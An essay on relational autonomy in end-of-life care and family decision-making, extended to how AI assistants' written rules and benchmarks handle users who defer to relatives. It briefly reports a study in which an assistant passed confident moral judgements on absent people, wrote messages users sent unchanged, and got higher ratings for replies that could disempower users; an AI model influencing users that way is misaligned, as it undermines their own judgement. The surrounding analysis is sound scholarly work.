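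If the father wants his daughter to decide, letting her do so satisfies both self-determination and family-determination. The two principles have different implications if he changes his mind. Under self-determination, she has authority because he gave it to her, so he can take it back. If family-determination is a separate principle, her authority has some other source, and his objection alone does not end it.

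*Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle* defends the standard Western principle of respect for autonomy, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made famous in their textbook of medical ethics. It argues that the principle is compatible with family-based decisions through specification, which means working out what a general principle requires in a particular setting. For the father who wants his daughter to decide, respecting his autonomy may mean talking to her first. This is a good reply when a patient delegates the decision. But it is hard to specify respect for the father's autonomy in a way that lets his family overrule him while he is competent and objecting, so Fan is right that the two principles sometimes conflict.

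Fan's use of "autonomy" for both principles is more doubtful. We can call a family autonomous in the way we call a town self-governing, but a self-governing town can overrule any of its residents. Family-determination may likewise protect a family from doctors and courts while leaving the patient unprotected from his family. Relatives also disagree. If the son wants surgery and the daughter wants hospice care, the doctor can believe that one of them is right without knowing which. Stoljar's account raised a similar difficulty about who should judge whether a norm is false. Fan would say the family, but a patient who objects is disputing the family's judgement.

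### Ho on family influence and undue pressure

Anita Ho (2008), in *Relational autonomy or undue pressure?*, defends the family's influence but leaves authority with the patient. She observes that Western bioethicists first worried about coercion by professionals and then became suspicious of relatives too. Clinicians sometimes presume that a patient who defers to her family is under undue pressure. Ho starts from the feminist idea that relationships help form the self, and argues that involving a family and considering its interests can be an essential part of promoting a patient's agency.

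For example, a retired builder with heart failure might decline an operation because his wife, who has arthritis, would have to nurse him for months. A doctor who thought that only the builder's own health should count might try to persuade him to leave his wife out of the decision. But the builder has looked after her for forty years, and a decision that ignored her would be less his own. In Garnett's terms, he is acting out of love rather than deferring to her will, since she may well want him to have the operation.

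Ho argues that clinicians must abide by a patient's expressed wishes unless there is abuse or neglect. Like Narayan's low threshold, this limit spares doctors from having to decide which families have good norms. But some pressure falls short of abuse. *She's Not Ready to Give Up Yet!*, an account of a clinical case, adds credible threats to the influences that may limit autonomy. A relative who tells a patient "You can't give up now" usually leaves her free to do otherwise. A son who says he will be heartbroken if his mother stops treatment is telling her something she may want to consider, but if he says he will stop paying her rent, he is making her choose between her home and her wishes.

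Liz Blackler's *Compromised Autonomy* (2016) addresses families who unduly pressure patients into decisions that do not fit the patients' earlier values. Such a mismatch is a useful warning, because a nurse may remember what the patient previously said and notice the change. It is weak evidence of undue pressure by itself, since people often change their minds when they are dying. A man who always said he would refuse a ventilator may agree to a week on one after his daughter tells him her baby is due.

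*"The Patient Is Being Pressured!" Coercion Versus Relational Autonomy* describes a patient of this sort, whose decisions appeared contrary to his own desires. The case discussion suggests that relational autonomy might have helped hospital staff understand him. It might well have, since a patient can want to stop treatment and also want his children to feel that he fought for them, and both desires are his. But staff could also use the idea to reassure themselves about a patient who is afraid of his children, because giving in to family can almost always look like devotion. They would need to ask, as Oshana would, what would happen to him if he refused.

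### Offering the truth

In "Offering truth" (1993), an article on cancer patients who do not know their diagnosis, the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman described an approach in which the doctor asks the patient how much she wants to know and who should make the decisions, rather than automatically telling her everything or hiding it from her. She has a right to the truth but may decline to hear it. Blackhall and colleagues cite Freedman when they recommend asking. Philosophers would call this a second-order question, because the doctor asks how she wants to decide about chemotherapy before asking whether she wants it.

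Cochella and Pedersen give doctors a script for a similar conversation, adapted from the physician James Hallenbeck. The doctor talks to the family first. He thanks them for telling him their preferences, asks what they fear would happen if he spoke to the patient, and asks how she has dealt with illness in the past. He explains his own values and says he will check with her that she wants things handled this way. He also warns them that he must follow her answer, whatever it is.

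Suppose the Greek woman's doctor has done this and sees her alone with a professional interpreter. "Some of my patients want to hear everything about their illness," he says, "and others would rather I talked to their family. What would you like?" She says her son takes care of such things. The doctor asks whether she means the news, the decisions or both. "Both," she says. "He knows me." When he asks why she prefers this, she says she nursed her husband through his last illness, read every letter from the hospital, and doesn't want to read another. He asks if there is anything she would want to know even if her son disagreed. She says that if she won't live until Easter, she wants her sister to come from Patras before she dies.

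The doctor asked the patient, and learned that she wants her son to decide about chemotherapy and that she has one wish that depends on her prognosis. He can tell the son to invite her sister now. The patient may guess what the invitation means, but she seems to have understood that when she asked for it. She has also given her own reasons for deferring to her son, as Westlund's condition requires. The doctor would not have learned about her sister if he had kept silent, as the family asked, or read her the scan report.

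### When a patient cannot say no

The conversation went well partly because this woman could have given a different answer. Another woman might also say "ask my son", but because she has never contradicted him or because, like the physician's wife in Benson's example, she no longer thinks that her own explanations count. Cochella and Pedersen suggest following up with "Why do you prefer to do it this way?", which would help the doctor tell the two women apart. He should not insist on an answer, though, because refusing to work through her son until she had justified herself would be paternalistic.

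The clinician can do more about the conditions under which he asks the patient. The woman in the original case spoke through a relative, who could soften the question or the answer. Cochella and Pedersen recommend a professional translator, preferably one not related to the patient, and note that federal law requires health care systems that accept Medicare money to offer one free. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, a narrative review, describes a young Latina immigrant with terminal cancer whose male relatives dominated the decisions, so clinicians had little direct conversation with her. Menon and colleagues (2020), writing from Singapore, argue that relational understandings of autonomy in principle justify professionals and relatives stepping in to help patients make decisions. On that argument, a clinician who arranged to speak with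 such a patient through an independent interpreter would be supporting her autonomy, while relatives who spoke in her place would not.

A woman may live in her son's house and depend on him for her meals. An interpreter does not change that, and a doctor can't change it during an appointment. But the doctor can ask whether she is worried about disagreeing with her son, and offer to tell him her decision for her.

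Illness can also make it hard to say no. A patient in severe pain may hand over her decisions because she is exhausted, and want them back a week later. Mackenzie's three dimensions of autonomy include much more than reasoning skill, and she and Rogers have argued that cognitive tests alone do not show whether many dying patients can decide. The doctor should therefore tell the patient when first asking that she can always change her mind, and ask again when her condition changes.

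### Asking as a breach of the family's rule

In some families the rule is that the patient should not have to face the question "How much would you like to know?" Blackhall and colleagues mention an Italian oncologist who reported that people in Italy see autonomy as isolating, and as a burden on patients too sick and too poorly informed to make meaningful choices. They also mention reports that Chinese and Ethiopian families oppose disclosure because it takes away the patient's hope. If these families are right, the doctor does some of the harm by asking, because the question implies that there is something to know.

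Cochella and Pedersen's doctor also takes a side when he warns the relatives that he will do what the patient says, because he has already decided that the patient chooses who decides. Someone who accepts Fan's principle of family-determination could reasonably object that this is still self-determination, applied to the choice of who decides. Offering the truth is fair to patients who want a family-centred decision, but it is not neutral between Fan's two principles.

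A doctor who doesn't ask whether a patient wants to know takes a side too, and his mistakes are usually worse than those of a doctor who asks. If he asks a woman who would rather he hadn't, she has an unpleasant moment and may guess that the news is bad. A woman who wanted to know but wasn't asked may go through months of chemotherapy she would have refused, and lose the chance to settle a quarrel or see her home again. She can't complain, because she doesn't know that anything was kept from her. Silence may also spare patients less than their families hope. Blackhall and colleagues think it is probably impossible to completely deceive seriously ill people who keep getting worse and going back to hospital.

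Doctors can make the breach smaller by asking earlier. If a clinic asked every new patient whom the doctor should talk to about serious news, no patient would have reason to take the question as a sign of bad news, and a daughter could hardly object that it had frightened her mother. Doctors could also ask during advance care planning, when people discuss the care they would want if they became very ill. *Could life story work support relational autonomy in advance care planning?* suggests that a relational approach, which considers a person's family, culture and past, may help people from collectivist cultures take part in this planning.

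Some doctors worry that the law forbids them to withhold a prognosis. According to Cochella and Pedersen, American doctors are not liable for this, in the appropriate context, if the patient has clearly said that she does not want bad news, or if telling her could cause significant harm, as with a severely depressed patient at risk of suicide. The exception for harm needs narrow limits, because a family's fear that their mother will give up hope is also a fear of harm. If that fear were enough, doctors could withhold a prognosis without asking the patient whether she wants to know it.

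### Relational autonomy in end-of-life care

In a systematic review, Gómez-Vírseda, de Maeseneer and Gastmans (2019) examined how writers on end-of-life care use the idea of relational autonomy. They searched eight databases and analysed fifty articles by authors in eighteen countries. More than half of the articles were from the previous five years. They found no agreed definition. Some articles rely on a causal account and others on a constitutive one. Many develop the idea mainly by contrasting it with a simplified individualism, and six contain tables that list individual and relational features as opposites. Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues point out that no defender of individual autonomy would recognise their own view in such a table.

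In the hardest cases, when a patient and her family disagree, most of these writers give priority to the patient, as an individualist would. They regard it as unwarranted paternalism, pressure or manipulation when relatives or professionals overrule her, even for her own good. Their approach differs more from an individualist's in ordinary cases, where they want clinicians to invite relatives in and help patients think, instead of protecting patients from every outside influence.

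Several of the articles discuss three levels of family involvement. Relatives may decide together with the patient, decide because she asked them to, or decide alone although she wanted to take part. Some writers accept the first two as expressions of relational autonomy and describe the third as compromised autonomy. The Greek woman did not fit any of these levels when her relatives approached the surgeon, because they were deciding what she should know and nobody had asked her what she wanted. Offering to tell the truth is useful mainly for patients in her position, because it lets the doctor find out which level applies.

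Other proposals in the review would shift more authority away from the patient. Under moderate familialism, the family has the "default but not the absolute authority", so relatives decide unless the patient objects. This would suit many of the Korean Americans in the Los Angeles survey. But if a patient's family keeps the diagnosis from her, she can't object, because she doesn't know there is a decision to make. A familial advance directive, which the patient and her family sign together, avoids this problem because she takes part in writing it.

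Krishna and colleagues propose a "welfare approach" based on practice in Singapore. A team of professionals makes the final decision after considering the patient's best interests and her relationships. She keeps her autonomy as long as her choices do not reduce her overall welfare. The approach protects her from a family that wants futile treatment, but it also allows the team to overrule her for her own good, which is paternalism even though the team consults her relatives.

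Most of the articles recommend something less drastic, a continuing dialogue among patient, relatives and staff. They also list obstacles: departments are busy and short of staff, confidentiality limits what clinicians can tell relatives, and relatives under stress may not be able to take part. Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues quote other researchers on "a curious contrast" between the wealth of criticism of individualism and the shortage of alternatives in practice. Alternatives do seem to be needed, since the later *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics* (Gómez-Vírseda, de Maeseneer and Gastmans, 2020) reports that decisions focused only on the individual are a poor match for patients' preferences at the end of life.

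A doctor can ask whether the patient or someone else should decide in a few minutes, without settling any of the theoretical disputes. Acting on the answer takes longer. If the Greek woman's son chooses chemotherapy, the doctor will have to explain its side effects to him and then decide what to say when she asks why she feels so ill.

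## AI assistants: their written rules, their tests and their place among a user's relationships

When the Greek woman said that her son took care of such things, her doctor could hear how she said it, and he could ask her again at the next appointment. An AI assistant usually has only the words a user types, and it may have no memory of her when she next writes. It also follows rules that its developer wrote for a great many people, so the developer has partly decided in advance how the assistant will treat people who leave their decisions to others.

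*Claude's Constitution* contains one such set of rules, for Claude, the assistant made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic announced the text in January 2026, in *Claude's new constitution*, and uses it to train Claude. The text's main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text, so it is better evidence of what the company wants than of what users get.

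### Decisions within a user's own purview

Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to decide about "things within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it that way. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs.

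The programmer does not have to show that he has reflected well, or that his preferences have no oppressive source. In Daventry's terms, Anthropic is protecting the programmer's authority to govern himself, whether or not he does so. Khader has reason to welcome this, since a woman living under unjust norms keeps the same claim to decide as the men around her.

Much depends on the word "purview", however. A father who asks for a letter declining a job on behalf of his grown daughter is making a decision within her life, not his. Anthropic deals with part of this problem by distinguishing Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other people, whose interests matter but whose instructions do not bind it. The principals are Anthropic, users, and operators, the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude. A user's parents are not principals, so their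 wishes become instructions only if the user adopts them. This is close to what Fan calls self-determination, because a family has only the authority that the member gives it.

Claude cannot see who is typing. Suppose a son describes his mother's cancer and asks for a letter telling the hospital to discuss her treatment only with him. He is the user, and she is a third party whose interests Claude should consider. The letter carries out her decision if she asked him to write it. Otherwise, an assistant that simply follows his instructions helps put Fan's principle of family-determination into practice, although nobody at Anthropic chose it. In families where one person handles all the correspondence, rules that protect the user may protect the relative who already has the most power.

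Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It warns against lecturing people who have not asked for ethical guidance and against condescending to them about their ability to make informed decisions. But it wants Claude to volunteer information a user would probably want, unless other considerations outweigh this duty.

Suppose a man asks Claude to help him write a resignation letter because the elders of his church want him to manage its shop. If he has pasted in his contract, and it shows that he will lose his annual bonus by leaving before March, Claude should probably tell him. It should not tell him that the elders have no right to choose his work. Asking whether he wants to manage the shop is harder to classify, because the question contains no information or judgement but he may still hear it as a criticism of his church.

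### Reliance that a user would endorse on reflection

Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude need not teach him. This changes if he has said he wants to become a better programmer.

This is a procedural test, because it allows any reliance the person would approve of. Like Christman's test, it depends on how she would respond on reflection. Anthropic's guidance on manipulation also comes close to Christman's concern with how a desire arose. Anthropic treats it as a red flag if Claude is influencing someone in a way that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. A woman who learned that an assistant had flattered her every evening to keep her talking would probably feel alienated from her fondness for it.

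Relying on an assistant can change the judgement a person would use to reflect on that reliance. A student who has had Claude write his essays for three years may say he doesn't regret it, partly because he never found out what writing them would have taught him. Benson objected to Christman's test on similar grounds. Anthropic also tells Claude not to foster reliance that is against a person's genuine interest. This may protect the student, but it requires someone to judge what his interests are. Anthropic does not settle what Claude should do if it thinks that reliance the student would endorse is bad for him.

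Anthropic wrote its test for reliance on Claude, but we could also apply it to reliance on parents or priests. An assistant that held a user's elders to a stricter standard than itself would be hard to defend. But to apply the test, Claude would have to guess from a few lines of text whether a woman would endorse an upbringing it knows almost nothing about, and Anthropic warns against assuming too much about what users "really" want.

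In another passage, Anthropic says it thinks people can properly depend on a doctor or an encyclopedia whose claims they cannot check, as long as the source is reliable and their trust responds to whether it is. This standard applies to what Garnett calls deferring to someone's judgement. The widow who consults her religious teacher meets it if she would stop when his advice turned out badly, but not if she defers to his will. A believer might answer that she trusts the teacher's office and not the man. The standard is little help here, because people who disagree about religion will also disagree about whether the office is a reliable source.

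Anthropic also treats a user's relationships as part of her wellbeing. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. Drawing on "humanity’s accumulated wisdom", Anthropic condemns flattery and fostering isolation, and regards encouraging genuine connection as a form of care. The reflective test leaves out these values. They make Anthropic's view causally relational at most, since it treats good relationships as helping people live well, not as part of what it is to decide for oneself.

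In the same passage, Anthropic counts both enabling unhealthy patterns and moralising as faults. A woman might hand her wages to her brother each month and ask Claude to help her plan a budget from the allowance he gives back. Readers may disagree about whether this is an unhealthy pattern or a family pooling its money. Claude would have to decide which it was, or help with the budget without deciding.

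### Answers from inside a practice

Anthropic thinks Claude can explain what a tarot card means when someone asks. The context makes clear that Claude is answering within the practice of tarot reading, not vouching for it, and the user can still ask whether tarot predicts anything. Claude should take more care with practices that could do harm, such as some alternative medicine.

An assistant could answer religious questions in the same way. If a widow asks how long her community expects her to mourn, it can tell her without discussing whether she should mourn at all. This suits the choice-respecting stance, and she can ask the other question whenever she likes.

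Answering from inside a tradition is harder when its members disagree. An assistant explaining the verse from which Amal learned shyness might leave out the reading that supports women who want to propose. Anthropic asks for balanced information on religious and other controversial subjects, which favours giving both readings. A strict teacher could complain that listing respectable opinions already encourages a woman to choose among them. Some families object for a similar reason when a doctor asks a patient how much she wants to know.

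Anthropic discusses the case of someone with a difficult diagnosis who may want to explore it without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. Claude may need to gently find out what she wants to know, which is close to Freedman's approach of offering the truth. Claude may leave things unsaid if she prefers that, but Anthropic does not want it to deceive her.

A tradition can also reach users through an operator. Operators may restrict the subjects Claude discusses and give it another name and personality. In some cases they may switch off its default of giving balanced views on controversial questions, for example to help people practise debating. A religious school might therefore try to build an assistant that answers only from the school's own teaching.

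Anthropic lets operators limit Claude's help but not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should never manipulate them psychologically against their own interests. This resembles Galston's condition that groups must let their members leave. A pupil who asked a religious school's assistant about marrying outside the faith might get no advice, but she would know to ask somebody else, which helps only if she has somebody else to ask.

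Claude talks to far more people than a careers officer does, so nudging them towards its own views could make a whole society think more alike. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to be wary of promoting its views and to respect users' right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Anthropic admits that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral, and a community that expects young people to accept their elders' conclusions may not recognise a right to reach their own.

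But leaving a subject alone is also a policy that an assistant repeats in every conversation. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message and look for the best way to respond to all of them. If a thousand people write that their parents have chosen whom they will marry, some will be happy, some resigned and some frightened. Only congratulating them would fail those who are frightened, while warning them all about coercion would offend many of the others. The exercise helps Claude notice both mistakes, but it does not determine how many people Claude may offend to reach one who needs help.

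### OpenAI's rules and the international safety report

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules as the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. In February 2025 OpenAI announced a new version and wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", which includes not steering them with an agenda. "Best" could mean best by the users' own standards, or best for them whatever their standards.

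By default, OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view and to describe the main positions fairly where people disagree. It makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, which a model should plainly call wrong. This exception could also apply to less obvious cases, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes free choice of employment and free consent to marriage. A family that forbids an adult daughter to take a job seems to interfere with her free choice of employment, while a daughter who asks her parents to choose a job for her is exercising it. An assistant would need to find out which had happened before applying the exception to her family.

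OpenAI's approach to reliance differs from Anthropic's. According to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance covers signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to notice when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support, and to encourage them to contact other people and seek professional help. In October 2025 it also added a section to the Model Spec on respecting users' real-world ties.

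Under OpenAI's definition, whether an attachment is unhealthy depends on how it affects a person's life, whatever she thinks of it. Suppose a widower talks to an assistant every evening and has stopped visiting his sister. He has thought about this and is glad, because his sister bores him. His reliance is acceptable by Anthropic's reflective test, though Anthropic's remarks about isolation might still give Claude a reason to mention his sister. By OpenAI's definition, his reliance may be unhealthy simply because the assistant has replaced her. OpenAI's definition is more substantive in this respect, because it rests on the assumption that human company is good for people.

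That assumption is usually right, but Rössler warns that relationships can also obstruct autonomy. A young woman may be writing to an assistant because her relatives are pressing her. If the assistant encourages her to seek support at home, it sends her back to the people she needs advice about. It would do better to ask whom she trusts.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI, alongside effects on the labour market. The concern is people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, and the report mentions early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

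Although the report cites Mackenzie and Stoljar, most procedural theorists could accept this description of the risk. How relational it is depends on what the ability to act includes. Suppose a woman knows all about a job abroad, but her father keeps her passport. She can make an informed choice but cannot act on it. If the ability to act includes having her passport, the description covers Oshana's concern with power as well as the mental abilities that interest Friedman and Christman. If it includes only her own skills, then on this description her father has not reduced her autonomy.

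### What the tests can detect

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, tests whether AI assistants support users' agency. It uses language models to write messages from imaginary users and to grade the assistants' replies. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. The researchers found that support for agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values.

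An assistant could score well on this benchmark without being able to tell chosen deference from lost autonomy. In a test message, for example, a man might say that his elders decide where he works. An assistant could leave his values alone by not questioning this, or leave the decision to him by refusing to choose a job for him, without learning whether he is afraid of the elders. Unless the designers gave the imaginary man a fear, there is none to discover. The benchmark is better suited to showing whether the assistant itself takes over a user's decisions.

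In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form distorted beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean a hundred such conversations in every million.

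In some of the conversations that worried the researchers, Claude passed confident moral judgements on people it knew only from the user's account. In others it wrote whole personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Philosophers use the example of the hypnotist to ask whether people's values are still their own. The researchers were asking the same question about the assistant's influence.

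We can therefore learn little from the study about influences that began at home. Suppose a woman's family taught her that her wishes do not count, and Claude writes an obedient letter for her. The letter may express her present values exactly, in which case Claude has not distorted them. Researchers might still flag the conversation because Claude wrote every word, but they would have the same reason to flag a letter for a woman who had thought hard before deciding to obey and was bad at writing letters.

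The study also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. This is a problem for measuring reflective endorsement by asking users whether they liked a reply. A user may like a reply at the time because of flattery or false certainty that she would reject if she thought about it later.

OpenAI has tested how its models respond to signs of emotional reliance and other kinds of distress. According to Search Engine Journal, the company changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour, which includes encouraging people to turn to others offline. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and from reviews by clinicians. They do not measure whether people who followed this encouragement found relatives who supported them or who made their decisions for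 them.

A test of how assistants handle deferential users could use pairs of imaginary users who send the same opening message for different reasons. For example, two users based on Westlund's two fundamentalist women could each ask for help withdrawing from a college course because her husband wants her at home. One would have her own reasons and give them if asked, while the other could only repeat her husband's. An assistant would do well if its questions brought out this difference without insulting either woman.

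Designers who followed another philosopher would describe a different pair of women. On Friedman's account, the women should differ in how much they care about obeying. On Oshana's account, the designers might give only one of them a bank account and the right to a divorce. Before grading the assistant's replies, the designers would have to decide which woman was autonomous.

### A relationship that the provider can change

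Hendrik Kempt and colleagues count machines among the relations that can support a person's autonomy. One argument for this view starts from Stoljar's objection to Westlund that people become answerable only where somebody challenges them. A woman whose neighbours all agree with her husband could ask an AI assistant for the best objections to his authority and try to answer them, without anyone in the village knowing. If the assistant treated the decision as hers, it might also restore some of the kind of confidence that the physician's wife loses in Benson's example.

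An assistant probably supports answerability less well than a friend or relative does. An aunt who challenges her niece will remember the conversation next week and may ask about it again. Westlund's answerable person feels she owes others a reply, and few people would feel that way towards a program they can close. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good, not out of compulsion. But friends also want things from us, and we learn a good deal about ourselves by deciding when to give way to them.

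In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, raised the related worry that if people leave more of the listening and comforting to endlessly patient systems, they may come to expect different things of each other. Taylor held that people work out who they are partly by struggling against what others want to see in them. Someone used to an assistant that always gave way might find her father's objections harder to bear, and be less willing to argue with him.

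In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Arianna Manzini and colleagues propose judging such relationships by values found in good relationships between people, including benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They say a relationship with an assistant can go wrong by harming users directly, limiting their personal development, exploiting their emotional dependence, or making them materially dependent on the assistant without an adequate commitment to their needs. Kempt's claim is compatible with this, since a machine might support a user's autonomy only when the relationship avoids these faults. On this approach, a user's endorsement of a relationship is not enough to make it appropriate.

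The worry about commitment is especially serious because the provider can change an assistant without the user's agreement. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers. The written rules can change too. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution in important ways, and OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not announce every update in a blog post. A user may find that the assistant she confides in has become more reserved and have no way of learning why.

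Parents can also change a relationship on their own, for example by refusing to speak to a daughter who has moved away. But she knows who did this and can plead with them or ask an aunt to intervene. An assistant adjusts its replies to its user during a conversation, but the people who decide its general character have probably never heard of that user.

Users have some control over an assistant. Anthropic lets them change some of Claude's habits, within limits set by operators, who work within limits set by Anthropic. For example, users can ask for harsh feedback, or ask Claude not to suggest professional help when they only want to vent and show no sign of being at risk. They can also switch to a rival assistant, which is far easier than leaving a family. This difference matters on Oshana's account. A provider has power over the assistant, but it does not normally have power over where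 a user lives or works, as a brother does if he decides which jobs his sister may take. The provider gains more of this power if a user comes to rely on the assistant for most of her large decisions.

Assistants also differ from human advisers in accountability. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional whom others trust to use judgement. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* objects that we give professionals this discretion partly because others can sue them, fire them or strike them off, and nobody can do these things to Claude. Someone may still be accountable, since people can sue the company that makes an assistant. But a patient who thinks her doctor has steered her towards her son's choice can ask the doctor to explain himself and complain about him by name. A user who suspects an assistant of steering her can ask it for its reasons,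 but she cannot question the people who trained it.

This gives people a reason to prefer assistants that strengthen their other relationships over those that replace them. Suppose an assistant helps a man prepare to tell his father that he does not want to take over the family farm. If the provider changes the assistant a month later, the man has still spoken to his father, and the two can keep talking about the farm without the assistant.

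## One request to an assistant, answered under six accounts

A woman asks an assistant to write a letter declining an offer of work abroad. She has told it that her parents and her religious teacher will decide whether she takes the job, but little else. Six kinds of account of autonomy give the assistant different reasons to learn more about her, and they do not all support the same reply.

The entries below are inferences from the work of the philosophers who developed these accounts. Those philosophers were not writing about letters to employers, and some of them might draw different inferences.

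| Account | What the assistant would need to know | Reply it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt, Friedman, Christman) | Whether she cares about being guided by her elders, and still would if she considered how she came to | Write the letter if so; otherwise help her work out what she wants |
| Answerability (Westlund, Benson) | Whether she would give reasons of her own for leaving the decision to them, and thinks her reasons count | Write the letter, and take an interest in her reasons without demanding them |
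| Content of norms (Stoljar in 2000) | Whether the rule that elders decide is false, for instance because it binds only daughters, and whether she can see this | If the rule is false, put an argument against it to her |
| Social conditions (Oshana) | What would happen if she took the job, and who controls her passport, money and home | Tell her about her rights and where she could get practical help |
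| Three dimensions (Mackenzie) | Her options, her values and skills, and whether she and others treat her as entitled to decide | Write the letter, treat her as entitled to decide, and mention options she may not know of |
| Low threshold (Narayan) | Whether anyone is coercing her | Write the letter unless there are signs of coercion |

Her message contains almost none of the information in the middle column, though she could easily supply some of it. For example, she knows if someone has threatened her, although she may be afraid to write it down. But she may not know how she would feel about the origins of her obedience, because she may never have thought about them.

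The low threshold requires the least information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view held by the philosopher Sarah Buss, who thinks a person's autonomy is impaired only if an affliction such as intense pain, fear or depression seriously distorts her reasoning. An assistant that followed Buss would also look out for a woman too frightened to think clearly, even if nobody meant to frighten her.

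None of the six accounts gives the assistant a good reason to withhold the letter. If Oshana is right that the woman lacks power over her own life, refusing to write it won't give her more. If Stoljar is right that she cannot see that a rule is false, having to write the letter herself won't help her see it. The accounts differ about what the assistant should do besides writing the letter.

### Two replies

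An assistant with a choice-respecting stance might answer like this:

> Here is a draft. "Dear Ms Bakker, Thank you for offering me the position in your Rotterdam office, and for the time you and your colleagues gave to my interviews. I have discussed the offer with my family, and I am not able to accept it. I enjoyed meeting the team, and I wish you well in finding the right person." You can take out the mention of your family if you would rather keep your reasons private.

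An assistant with an autonomy-promoting stance might answer like this:

> I can help you write this, but first, do you want the job yourself? Do your parents and your teacher know what you think of it, and what would happen if you accepted it without their agreement? It is natural to want their advice, but you are an adult and the decision is yours. If you need time to think, I could ask the employer for another week.

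The first reply treats her as a competent adult who has asked for something reasonable. Its wording is careful too, since "I am not able to accept" doesn't say who decided, while "I have decided" would have contradicted what she said. But if she badly wants to go and was hoping somebody would ask, she gets only a polite letter.

The second reply tells her that she may be able to get more time, which she may not have realised. She said that her elders decide and did not ask who should, but the assistant told her that the decision is hers. She has to answer personal questions before she gets the letter, and if a brother reads her messages, the question about disobeying could cause trouble for her.

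Anthropic generally holds what Claude does on its own initiative to a higher standard than what a user asks it to do. She asked for the letter but not for the remark about whose decision it is. If each did some harm, the remark would be harder to excuse.

### The case that the choice dissolves

Several relational accounts suggest that an assistant could often both strengthen her autonomy and respect her tradition, although the two replies make these look like alternatives. The argument below combines claims from several philosophers, none of whom makes it in full.

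The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, asked what enables people to be autonomous and replied that "the answer is not isolation, but relationships", such as those with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones. Friedman says that relationships can give people role models and self-confidence. Trudy Govier holds that people can reflect for themselves only if they trust their own judgement enough to keep relying on it when others criticise them. Mackenzie adds that a person can go on regarding herself as entitled to speak for herself only if others recognise that entitlement.

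The philosopher Carolyn McLeod describes how this trust can fail. Anna miscarried six weeks into a pregnancy and was in turmoil afterwards. People tend not to see such a loss as a reason for grief, and say things like "it was a blessing in disguise". McLeod thinks Anna became less able to put her feelings into words partly because the people around her did not take those feelings seriously. A daughter whose family laughs at her interest in working abroad may similarly stop trusting that interest. If they ask her about it instead, she may come to understand it better, whatever they then decide.

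Suppose the assistant helps the woman tell her parents and her teacher what the job is and why it interests her, and they still make the decision. If she cares deeply about being guided by them, she is acting on that commitment, and they now know her own wish. She gives her reasons to the people whose questions matter most to her, as answerability requires. They treat her as someone whose reasons count, and nobody has interfered with her choice. Her tradition may also benefit, because if her elders are supposed to judge what is good for her, they will judge better if they know what she hopes for.

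On this argument, the assistant was wrong to assume that the more other people take part in her decisions, the less autonomous she must be. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on socially assistive technology, reports that similar arrangements between people felt empowering or oppressive depending on whether users had real authority over the terms. It proposes asking "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it alone?" A woman may rely on her parents for nearly everything and still decide when to do so.

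The argument is convincing for endorsement, answerability and the low threshold, and for two of Mackenzie's three dimensions. It is weaker on Oshana's account, because a woman whose father listens to her but keeps her passport has no more power than before. It fails on Stoljar's account if the rule that elders decide is false and the woman cannot see that, because a better conversation leaves the rule in place. The argument also depends on the elders being willing to listen. If she would be beaten for speaking up, encouraging her to do so would be dangerous.

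### Which relationships support autonomy

Nedelsky lists parents and teachers among the relationships that enable autonomy, and these are the people who will decide about the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that restrictive relationships can also hamper the ability to reflect, so an assistant cannot simply support whatever relationships the woman has.

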